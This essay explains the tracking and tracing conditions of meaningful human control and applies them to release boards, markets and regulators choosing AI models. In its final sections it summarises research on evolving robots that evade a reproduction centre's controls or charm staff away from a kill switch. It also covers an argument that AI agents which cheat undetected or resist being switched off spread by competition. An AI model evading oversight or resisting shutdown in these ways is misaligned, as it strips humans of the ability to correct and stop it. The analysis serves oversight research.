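# Meaningful human control over which AI models are trained and deployed: the tracking and tracing conditions

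## Tracking and tracing in the debate on autonomous weapons

Meaningful human control is the kind of control that keeps humans responsible for what a system does. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats worried that a human could take part in an attack without really controlling it. A similar worry applies to selection decisions, which affect which AI models or variants people train further, release, copy, restrict or withdraw. Companies make them when they choose which models to train further and release, customers when they choose which to pay for, and governments when they bar one from use. Making these decisions may not amount to controlling their results, although some writers infer from the decisions that humans breed AI much as they breed domestic animals. For example, a committee could approve every release yet be unable to refuse one,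 whatever the evidence against it, and an executive could sign for a model that nobody in the company understands. The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control has two conditions, tracking and tracing, which took shape in the weapons debate and bear on these two failures.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British non-profit that works to limit the harm weapons do. A few weeks earlier, a defence minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons systems would "always be under human control". Article 36 compared this assurance with a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence said it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without a human approving the shot, and that this could be lawful. The promise and the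 note do not strictly conflict, since some human always sets the parameters of a mission. Article 36 replied that setting parameters is not enough. If it were, the minister's promise would not rule anything out.

The organisation asked instead for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people who plan and launch an attack would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result. Control would lapse if a single weapon made several attacks that each required a new judgement about the target and the context.

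*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes "meaningful human control" as a major theme of the UN talks of May 2014. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. But people used the phrase loosely. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks", so they might have meant control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or each strike. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become a platitude that only seems to resolve the problem.

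The phrase "meaningful human control" was clearer in what it excluded than in what it required. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for UN delegates, started from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

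A human is "in the loop" when the system waits for the human's input before it acts. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use an example from Horowitz and Scharre to explain why this is not enough for meaningful control: an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator may be able to influence some parts of the process but not the most morally important ones, or may lack the information or the options to do anything except press the button. Even a person whose deliberate act makes a real difference to the outcome can lack meaningful control, if that person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can really do.

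Relying on machines does not in itself rule out meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and fires a missile that computers then guide. Horowitz and Scharre still regard the pilot as having meaningful control. They require the operator to make an informed and conscious decision, with enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. Others must also have designed and tested the weapon for control, and the operator must have trained to use it. A pilot can meet these conditions far from the target, and sitting next to a weapon does not guarantee that an operator meets them.

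The diplomats have still not agreed on rules. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states settled for further talks, with a group of experts to report in 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that they left open whether any new measures would be legally binding. The phrase is still in use, and the International Committee of the Red Cross put it in the title of its statement at the conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

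States had earlier endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* observes that the consensus goes no further, because even supporters of requiring meaningful human control disagree about what would make it meaningful.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, looked for the missing content in the literature on free will and moral responsibility. Libertarians in that debate hold that people are responsible for their actions only because they have a special power to decide that is independent of ordinary causes. A libertarian might well conclude that nobody is responsible when a person hands a decision to a machine, which has no such power. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if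 their actions have ordinary causes, as long as they have the right kind of rational control. This leaves room for control through a machine, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a compatibilist theory.

The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They argue that a person is morally responsible for an action only if the person has guidance control over it. Guidance control requires that the action come from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons, and that the mechanism be the person's own.

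A mechanism responds to reasons, in their moderate sense, if it allows the agent to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them across a broad enough range of circumstances. A person with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street in need of help may know that helping is right and carries no serious risk, but the phobia keeps them indoors. They recognise the reason to help but do not act on it. Potent drugs, some brain lesions and coercive threats can excuse people on the same ground.

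To apply this test, one imagines situations that did not happen and asks whether the person would have acted differently if there had been a strong reason to. Fischer and Ravizza use these imagined cases to learn about the mechanism that actually produced the action, much as one learns that a glass is fragile by thinking about what would happen if it fell. They do not require that the agent could have brought such a situation about.

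The second part rules out people who act on reasons that someone else has planted, through means such as brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to them because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly relied on a random process, and so cannot shift responsibility for the result to the coin.

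Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to weapons and other machines by treating the machine, together with its operators and interfaces, as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

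### The tracking condition

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to define knowledge. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but counterexamples had challenged this definition. In one, a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final between the same two players. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge.

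Nozick proposed that a person S knows a proposition P only if four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The third condition fails in the Wimbledon case. If Federer had gone on to lose the resumed match, the viewer would still have believed that he had won. The fourth condition goes beyond the first two by covering situations in which P still holds but other things are somewhat different. The third and fourth conditions are subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. The ordinary "if–then" of logic cannot express them, because it counts as true whenever its first half is false.

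Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the test to a machine that informs a soldier's decision. Suppose the soldier needs to know whether there are children at a target. The machine tracks that fact only if it would report children when they are present and not when they are absent.

Their clearest illustration is a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, an example from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. The program learns from labelled pictures until it sorts new ones without a mistake. But most of the wolf pictures have snow in the background and the husky pictures do not, and the program detects only the snow. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to label both correctly against many different backgrounds, including snow and green vegetation. A long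 run of correct answers therefore does not establish tracking, which also depends on whether the answers would have changed if the animals had changed and the scenery had stayed the same.

The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, as well as to the facts, and put those reasons into effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine that the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the military might in principle treat as a legitimate target. This affects the reasons for and against an attack, so the system's behaviour should change too. The system must also adapt if new facts change a commander's reasons. The full condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a human and the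 final effect. A system that fails this condition resembles a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug. A human may have caused its behaviour, but without the rational control that responsibility requires.

Applying the tracking condition takes a good deal of judgment. Machine-learning systems work with probabilities and make some mistakes, so someone has to decide how responsive to human reasons a system must be. The right threshold varies with the setting. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. A system's surroundings can also help it meet the condition. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet it on a road where cyclists have a separate lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track human reasons but leave open whose reasons these are, and later writers have disputed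 the point.

### The tracing condition

Philosophers of responsibility often illustrate "tracing" with the example of a drunk driver. A driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes does not meet the usual conditions for responsibility at that moment. We still blame the driver, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink, made knowing that they would be driving later and might have an accident. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else, such as a person who secretly drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes.

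Complex machines complicate this idea in two ways, because many people contribute to the outcome and software carries out some of the steps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots and collision avoidance systems, which steer aircraft away from one another in an emergency. Pilots normally defer to the system in split-second decisions, though they can override it. If a pilot neglects to check the equipment beforehand and it then prevents the right manoeuvre, the pilot may be responsible for the collision because of that neglect. But no pilot can check everything, so pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of those people failed in their task through no fault of the pilot's, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

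From this the two authors derive their second condition. Somewhere in the system's design or use there must be at least one human who

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for how the system affects the world, given the role they occupy.

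A single person must meet both requirement (a), which concerns technical understanding, and requirement (b), which concerns that person's view of their own role. If no such person exists, the system may still respond to reasons very well, but it resembles a brainwashed person whose behaviour follows someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, but do not claim that the two together guarantee it.

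Tracing matters before an accident as well as after one because, in their view, it is partly meant to ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm. Tracing also limits what the law can do by decree. A government can always declare a particular officer liable, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. If the officer lacked them, a conviction would be unfair and a court might well refuse it.

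### The programmers and the commanders

The tracing condition is demanding, and it can go unmet even when everybody involved means well. In one such case, a team of programmers builds an autonomous weapon and knows its limits in detail. They do not feel responsible for how the military uses it, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do.

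The programmers meet only requirement (a) and the commanders meet only (b). Tracing fails because no single person has both kinds of understanding that the condition requires. If the weapon then kills civilians in a situation that the programmers knew it could not handle, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The term comes from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. Horowitz and Scharre use "accountability gap" in much the same sense, and they call it the chief motive for demanding meaningful human control.

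One might object that somebody must be to blame for sending commanders into the field without proper training. If a senior official knew what the weapon could not do, knew that the commanders had not learned this, and recognised that they would be held responsible for the decision to deploy, then the harm traces back to that official, as the crash traces back to the driver's first drink. The objection shows that the example depends on there being no such official, but does not refute it. Before concluding that there is a responsibility gap, one therefore has to examine the whole chain of people involved.

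The gap is plausible, though. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has listed what a general would need to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well trained the operators are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because official procedures require it. They also cite research suggesting that people who come to depend on computers for their decisions feel less responsible for the consequences, which would weaken (b) as well as (a). They propose better training, so that people learn what the system can do and that they will be held responsible for it.

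### Control at a distance, and control for bad ends

Two consequences of the account go against common intuitions about control, and both matter for AI models.

The person in control need not be close to the event in space or time. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda disagrees. He argues that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures can keep sufficient control without any human taking part in the attack itself, because the procedures confine the weapon to circumstances in which it will behave as the commander intends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can pass through machines and long delays, but they think existing procedures may not be enough for future weapons, because commanders may not understand those weapons well enough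 to satisfy the tracing condition. The person whose reasons the system tracks may be a designer or legislator who never sees the battlefield.

The account also allows a system to be under meaningful human control while serving bad aims. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. Tracing holds, since the commander understands the weapon and is plainly culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracking holds too, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, however wrong, and to whichever features of the surroundings the commander wants it to respond to. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

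This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of their account. Elsewhere they agree with critics that current robots fail the tracking condition because the robots cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. The unlawful commander's weapon cannot follow it either, yet it passes, because it is measured against the commander's purposes rather than the law. They accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because those people disagree about which norms and values the system ought to follow. A verdict that a system is under meaningful human control is therefore incomplete without specifying whose reasons the system is supposed to track.

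## How the two conditions apply to choosing AI models

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote the two conditions for a device that acts, such as a weapon that fires or a car that brakes. In model selection, the actor is an organisation or a market that picks some models over others. Here the conditions apply to people's control over the process of choosing, which is separate from their control over the chosen model. A company might select a model carefully and still be unable to predict what it does, or release a fully controllable model only because nobody could stop the launch.

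In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) applies the conditions to anything from a single instrument to a whole research project, and replaces moral reasons with the standards of a scientific community. Ratti also treats control as a matter of degree, which increases as the two conditions are more fully met. The wider scope suits the choice of AI models because the boundaries of the system are unclear, and degrees of control suit it because most processes respond to reasons only partly.

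Before applying the two conditions to the choice of an AI model, one has to decide what the system includes, which traits are at issue, how responsive the system must be, and whose reasons count.

### The system, the trait and the threshold

In this literature, the word "system" already covers more than hardware. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the system for a self-driving car includes the vehicle, its operators, the surrounding traffic, and the social and legal arrangements for driving. By the same reasoning, a company's release process includes the researchers who run the tests, the committee that reads the results, the executives who can overrule the committee, and the deadlines they all work to.

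Whether the tracking condition is met can depend on whether we assess one company or the whole market. Suppose a company withdraws a model because it flatters people, and its users move to a rival's model that flatters them just as much. The company's decision responded to a good reason, but the amount of flattery in the market barely changed. It is legitimate to assess either, but the claim that humans control which models survive is about the market, and evidence about one careful company does little to support it.

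A verdict also has to name a trait, meaning a lasting feature of a model's behaviour, such as honesty or skill at hacking. A company with a strict test for hacking and no test for flattery may control its models' skill at hacking but not their tendency to flatter. Whoever picks a model for its skill at programming also gets every other trait its training produced, including ones nobody looked for.

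Fischer and Ravizza set a fairly low standard for how responsive to reasons an individual must be. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises their test, the mechanism behind an action must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, but need lead them to act on those reasons only in some. A committee that noticed every serious flaw but stopped only one flawed launch in twenty would arguably pass. The test is a sensible way to find out whether a person can act on reasons at all, but it is too lenient for a committee meant to keep harmful models off the market. The standard should presumably be stricter the more harm a model could do.

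Kozlovski points out that reasons often fail to single out one best option, which limits what responsiveness can require. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, where neither is better and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Two candidate models may be like this if one is more candid and the other is more patient with confused users. A committee that picks between them on a hunch has not lost control. Kozlovski leaves open how to adapt the framework to such cases. A modest adaptation would require only that the committee choose among the options the reasons allow, and that it change its choice if a strong reason ruled that option out.

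### Whose reasons, and which

People usually have several reasons for one action. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arranged such reasons on a scale from proximal (close to the action) to distal (further from it). Veluwenkamp quotes their example of a car steering right, whose driver may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Proximal reasons tend to be simple and immediate, while distal reasons are broader and include plans, values and social norms.

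A system can respond well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields when it should, but does not follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A release process can fail in the same way. It may respond within hours to a product manager's wish to launch this week, but hardly at all to the company's long-term interest in being trusted or the public's interest in not arming criminals.

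Kozlovski discusses a rule based on the scale that forbids a proximal reason from overriding a more distal one. A car following this rule would take back control if the driver's steering were about to cause a collision. The rule has some appeal for AI companies because it would put safety policy above launch dates. However, distance is a poor guide to importance. A tester's warning this morning may matter more than a ten-year plan to dominate the market, even though the plan is more distal. The scale helps people list the relevant reasons, but they still have to rank them.

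Veluwenkamp asks whether a system should track motivating reasons, which move people to act, or normative reasons, which justify what they do. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. Her motivating reason is this belief together with her wish to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, because normative reasons depend on the facts.

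He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, an overwhelming desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but we say that the addict lacks control because the good reasons to stop have no effect. On this reading, the unlawful commander's weapon, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted, would fail the tracking condition because it does not respond to the reasons against the attack. A company whose release process reliably picks whichever model keeps users talking longest would be in a similar position if that model harmed the users, because the process would respond to the executives' desire for growth but not to the reasons they ought to consider.

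Kozlovski doubts that meaningful human control depends on normative reasons alone. A gambling addict might tell a self-driving car to go to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. Customers may likewise choose an AI model for poor reasons, and a supplier that overrode them would take control away from them, even if its own reasons were good.

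Veluwenkamp himself raises another problem with normative reasons. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If so, a vehicle's operator and its designer have the same moral reasons, and we cannot tell which of them is responsible for the vehicle from the fact that it tracks those reasons. Likewise, if an AI model would help people make weapons, the company, its investors, the regulator and any passer-by all have the same reason to oppose its release. Responding to this reason does not put a process under the control of any one of them.

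He sees three possible solutions. One can deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting several popular moral theories. One can return to motivating reasons and give up the support of the theory of responsibility. Or one can use the tracing condition, rather than the tracking condition, to decide who is responsible. He finds this last solution the most plausible.

Baum and colleagues offer another answer, based on roles. They imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. She has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to make time for her students as their supervisor. Even if these duties rest on reasons that everyone shares, they apply to her because of the positions she holds. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only where someone holds such a role.

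The two answers fit together well enough for choosing models. People's roles determine which reasons count. A release committee has obligations to the people who will use the model, a procurement officer to the agency that will depend on it, and a legislator to the public. Tracing then identifies who is responsible for the choice. An assessment should compare the reasons these people acted on with the reasons their roles gave them, because a process may track the first and neglect the second.

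The idea is still open to the old complaint that it is vague, which Kozlovski attributes to Davidovic and Robbins, among others. The complaint is fair if someone simply declares a company's choices to be "under meaningful human control". It is much weaker if they name the system, the trait, the reasons and the threshold, because others can then check the claim.

### Measuring the conditions in cars

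Researchers have tried to measure whether the conditions hold in fields such as driving. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or the trial version of its Full Self-Driving software. Both systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to intervene. Tesla warned users of the trial version that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

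The interviews averaged 78 minutes and covered safety, trust and everyday use. Nobody explained meaningful human control to the drivers. Suryana and colleagues applied the two conditions afterwards, and counted tracking as met when the car behaved as drivers expected. Tracking failed because of technical limits, bad weather and poor roads, and drivers could also be dissatisfied with a technically adequate system. Tracing varied with how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and which of the two systems they used.

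*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier analysis of interviews with users of the trial version, found that drivers tended to feel safer and trust the car more when it tracked their reasons, with notable exceptions. Both studies rely on drivers' self-reports. The 103 drivers came largely from online groups of Tesla enthusiasts and their acquaintances, so they may not resemble other drivers.

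*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which 24 drivers used a simulator of a two-way country road. The car held 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel with enough force. Each driver completed four trials in each mode. In every trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. After each trial, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

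George and colleagues predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt. Only one held. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Slower reactions were significantly associated with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers could feel understood by a controller that was not responding to their intentions, if it did not resist them much.

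The sample was small, mostly young people connected to one university, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence about their method. Even so, the experiment gives a reason not to rely on people's impressions. Members of a release committee may feel that the company listens to them even if every launch would have gone ahead without them.

In the dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concludes that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking, but that one cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. This seems true of AI companies too. A record of which models a company released and which it stopped is evidence about tracking, but to judge tracing, one also has to know what particular people understood and what they thought they would answer for.

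### Four questions about a selection decision

A company's control over a selection decision is formal if someone has the authority to decide but the outcome would be much the same whatever reasons there were against it, or if no one who understands the decision answers for it. Control is substantive if someone has the authority and the decision meets both the tracking and the tracing condition. The same distinction applies to customers and governments. Four questions help to tell the two kinds of control apart:

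1. Who could have refused?
2. Would the outcome have differed had the reasons differed?
3. Did selection act on the trait or on a proxy?
4. Did one person both understand the choice and answer for it?

Asking who could have refused shows whether anyone had the authority to decide, which takes more than a right to object. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the action possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. A safety team has an advisory role if it writes "do not release" in a report that the launch team is free to ignore. It also matters whether a refusal would last, since a company cannot take back a model that others have already copied.

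Tracking mainly concerns whether the outcome would have differed if the reasons for or against release had been different. Suppose two boards each review 100 sound models and 100 unsound ones, where "unsound" means there is a decisive reason against release.

| Invented figures | Sound models approved | Unsound models approved | Unsound share of approved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | 98 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 49% |
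| Board B | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% |

Board A's decisions hardly depend on whether a model is sound. A decisive reason against release lowers the chance of approval by only 3 percentage points, compared with 80 at Board B, and the models Board A approves are almost as likely to be unsound as the models it received. Both boards have the authority to refuse models, and both use it. Board A can point to seven refusals, five of them correct, and describe in detail the five dangerous models it stopped, but that account would leave out the 95 dangerous models it approved.

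The overall approval rate also reveals little. If 95 of every 100 models that reach the boards are sound, Board A approves about 98% of all models and Board B 86%. A better board than either, which approved 99% of sound models and 1% of unsound ones, would approve 94% overall. If a company approves nearly every model, its board may be powerless, or its engineers may submit only good models because they know the board would refuse bad ones.

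Real companies release too few models for statistics like these, and outsiders rarely know which models were unsound, so other evidence is needed. One can look at what happened when serious bad news arrived shortly before a launch, or whether the company wrote down its grounds for refusal before it saw the results. A company could also test its own board by giving it a file on a fictitious model with a serious flaw.

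A large gap between the two approval rates would still not establish control, because approvals can covary with soundness in the wrong way. Board B might get its figures by refusing everything from one small team that happens to produce most of the unsound models. It would then refuse a sound model from that team too, and could approve an unsound one from another team. A board that approved 90% of unsound models and 10% of sound ones would respond to soundness just as strongly, but in the opposite direction. An automatic filter could also match Board B's figures in a company where nobody knew how the filter worked or felt answerable for its results, and this would meet the tracking condition at best, but not the tracing condition.

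Selectors often cannot observe a trait directly, so they use a proxy that is easy to measure, such as a benchmark score or user ratings. The same problem arises in the example of the wolves and the snow. To find out whether selection acted on the trait or the proxy, one looks for cases where the two differ. If two models get the same score on a programming test, but one saw the answers during training, selectors who care about skill should prefer the other, but they cannot do so if they see only the score, however conscientious they are.

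The last question, about tracing, depends on what "understand" means. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough, or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and observes that the framework deliberately leaves this open. If understanding meant complete knowledge of a large AI model's inner workings, hardly anyone could meet the condition. A more reasonable standard for a selection decision is that the person knows what the tests found, what they left out, who will use the model and what could go wrong.

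The tracing condition can be hard to meet. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant because an accredited computer system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and no access to its reasoning. He made the decision, yet he cannot explain the discrimination, and it would be unfair to blame him for it. An executive who approves a model because of a safety score they cannot interpret is in much the same position, except that they may have been able to ask for the full results or insist on tests they could follow. If they knew this and chose to do neither, responsibility traces back to that choice.

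### Many hands, many firms and competitive pressure

The tracing condition requires "at least one human", which seems too weak for decisions that hundreds of people shape. A large AI company probably has an engineer who understands a model, knows that others might blame them for it, and has no say over its release. If that engineer satisfies the condition, the condition is nearly worthless. Veluwenkamp adds that when many people contribute, the right people may be responsible without anyone else being able to identify them.

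Part of the reply is that the tracing condition requires more than naming a responsible person. As Kozlovski explains it, that person needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for them to act on their responsibility. The person who understands and answers for the choice of a model should therefore be one of those who could have refused it, so an engineer without that power would not qualify.

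Baum and colleagues write that responsibility "is not a pie", meaning that one person's share does not shrink because others are responsible too. If the user and the provider of an AI agent both contributed to a harm, each can owe a full explanation of it. By responsibility they mean answerability, a duty to give reasons for what one did, which a person can have without being to blame. Extending this account to AI companies requires caution because Baum and colleagues restrict it to cases with a single person in charge. They say it does not yet cover shared oversight or cases where an institution is in charge, and most decisions about which models to train or deploy involve one or the other. Finding one well-placed person therefore shows that tracing holds, but not that everyone who should answer for the decision will do so.

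A further objection is that each firm's choice may track its own reasons while the market's overall mix of models tracks no one's. Suppose ten companies each carefully choose and license the cheapest adequate model, and each would have switched if the model had been unsafe for its own purposes. All ten end up with the same model, so a single flaw can disable them all at once, though nobody decided to run that risk.

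Baum and colleagues describe the same pattern in one person's affairs. Over a working week, a research leader's AI agent turns down meetings, each time for a reason that makes sense on its own, such as a slot already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them, which the research leader would never have wanted. She can notice the pattern and change the agent's instructions, but in a market there may be no one able to do that.

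We can still ask the four questions about the market, but the answers may differ. Each of the ten companies may have substantive control over its own choice while no one controls the mix, because these are different systems. Veluwenkamp's worry is hardest to answer for the market. Everyone has a reason to avoid a market that depends on one fragile model, and the appeal to roles helps only if a regulator or other body has the job of watching the whole market and the power to change it. Without such a body, applying the conditions can show that control is missing but cannot create it. The problem is harder when millions of independent users, rather than ten companies, make the choices.

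On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a coercive threat can excuse a person, and an AI company might say that competitive pressure puts it in a similar position. It might argue that if it holds a model back, a rival will release one like it, and the company will lose its customers, investors and influence over how the technology develops.

Pressure to release a model does not always excuse a company as coercion would. On this theory, people are excused when they cannot respond to reasons, and a company that weighs lost revenue against a danger and then accepts the danger is responding to reasons, though perhaps badly. If it would have held the model back had the danger been greater, the pressure was one consideration among others and the company kept its control. If it would have released the model whatever the tests found, the tracking condition is not met. Its responsibility may still trace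 back to an earlier choice, as the drunk driver's does, if it took on debts or made promises to investors knowing that these would later make it impossible to hold a model back.

A company can also plead pressure as an excuse, but it still has a duty to answer. According to Baum and colleagues, an excuse concedes that something went wrong and argues only that blame would be unfair. The excuse may sometimes be good, but the better it is, the weaker the company's claim to control. If the company truly could not have refused the model, its approval was a formality, and it cannot also cite that approval as proof that humans were in charge.

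## Proposals to keep AI reproduction in human hands

In a loose sense, an AI model reproduces when people copy it, train a successor from it or imitate its design. Its fitness is how much people copy, fund or develop it relative to other models. Some researchers regard AI as domesticated because humans decide which models reproduce, and others want a central authority to guarantee that humans keep deciding. Even then, humans may not control what the resulting models are like. Roboticists planning machines that would reproduce more literally had already encountered this problem.

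### A reproduction centre for robots

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of meaningful human control to physical robots that reproduce and evolve. Each robot has a digital specification that plays the role of DNA. A computer mixes the specifications of two parents, or randomly alters one, and a facility builds the offspring from 3D-printed parts and ready-made components such as batteries and sensors. Robots that perform well have a better chance of becoming parents. Engineers would design the evolutionary process rather than the robots themselves. This weakens human influence over the result, because evolution is partly random and useful changes often arrive in large, unpredictable steps.

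Eiben and colleagues worry about three outcomes. The robots could multiply until they exhaust local energy or raw materials. They could become good at their task in harmful ways, for instance by dismantling houses for the stone. Or they could become so capable and dependable that people let them arrange human life.

The main proposed safeguard is to confine reproduction to one or a few centres. A centre would count the robots, cap the number built each day, test new robots before releasing them, and have a "kill switch" that stops all reproduction. Simulations would forecast how the robots would evolve, and even rough forecasts could help, as weather forecasts do. Designers would also try to give the robots lasting values, such as not wanting to reproduce elsewhere. Since evolution can change these values, the centre would have to check that every new robot had them.

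The robots might evolve ways around these measures. They could stop sharing data about themselves, so Eiben and colleagues suggest a compulsory recorder like the one in an aircraft. They could find another way to reproduce, which the centre might prevent by controlling the supply of some essential ingredient. A robot with big eyes or endearing sounds might also persuade the staff to give it extra energy, or make them reluctant to press the switch. The staff would still have the authority to stop it, but they would be responding to its charm rather than to the reasons for stopping it.

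Eiben and colleagues conclude that their measures satisfy the tracking condition to a significant extent, because people could see whether evolution was serving human interests and halt it if not. They consider the tracing condition not yet fully met, because nobody understands well enough how the evolution of robots unfolds. Their conclusion about tracking seems generous, because tracking requires that staff would refuse a robot when there was good reason to, as well as being able to. A centre could have a working off switch and excellent records and still approve nearly every dangerous robot.

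### Competition and domestication

The dispute about AI in general starts with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some win more users than others. A more exact version of the conditions also requires the trait in question to be part of the reason its bearers leave more copies.

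Hendrycks looks to competition among companies and states, rather than to these conditions, to explain which traits will spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first's can and more, so they will tend to do better whenever undetected cheating gives an advantage. Agents that are hard to switch off will likewise tend to stay in use longer. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they spread the system at the expense of humans, whether or not it has intentions. A careful developer cannot solve the problem alone, since less careful rivals can still build the fitter agents.

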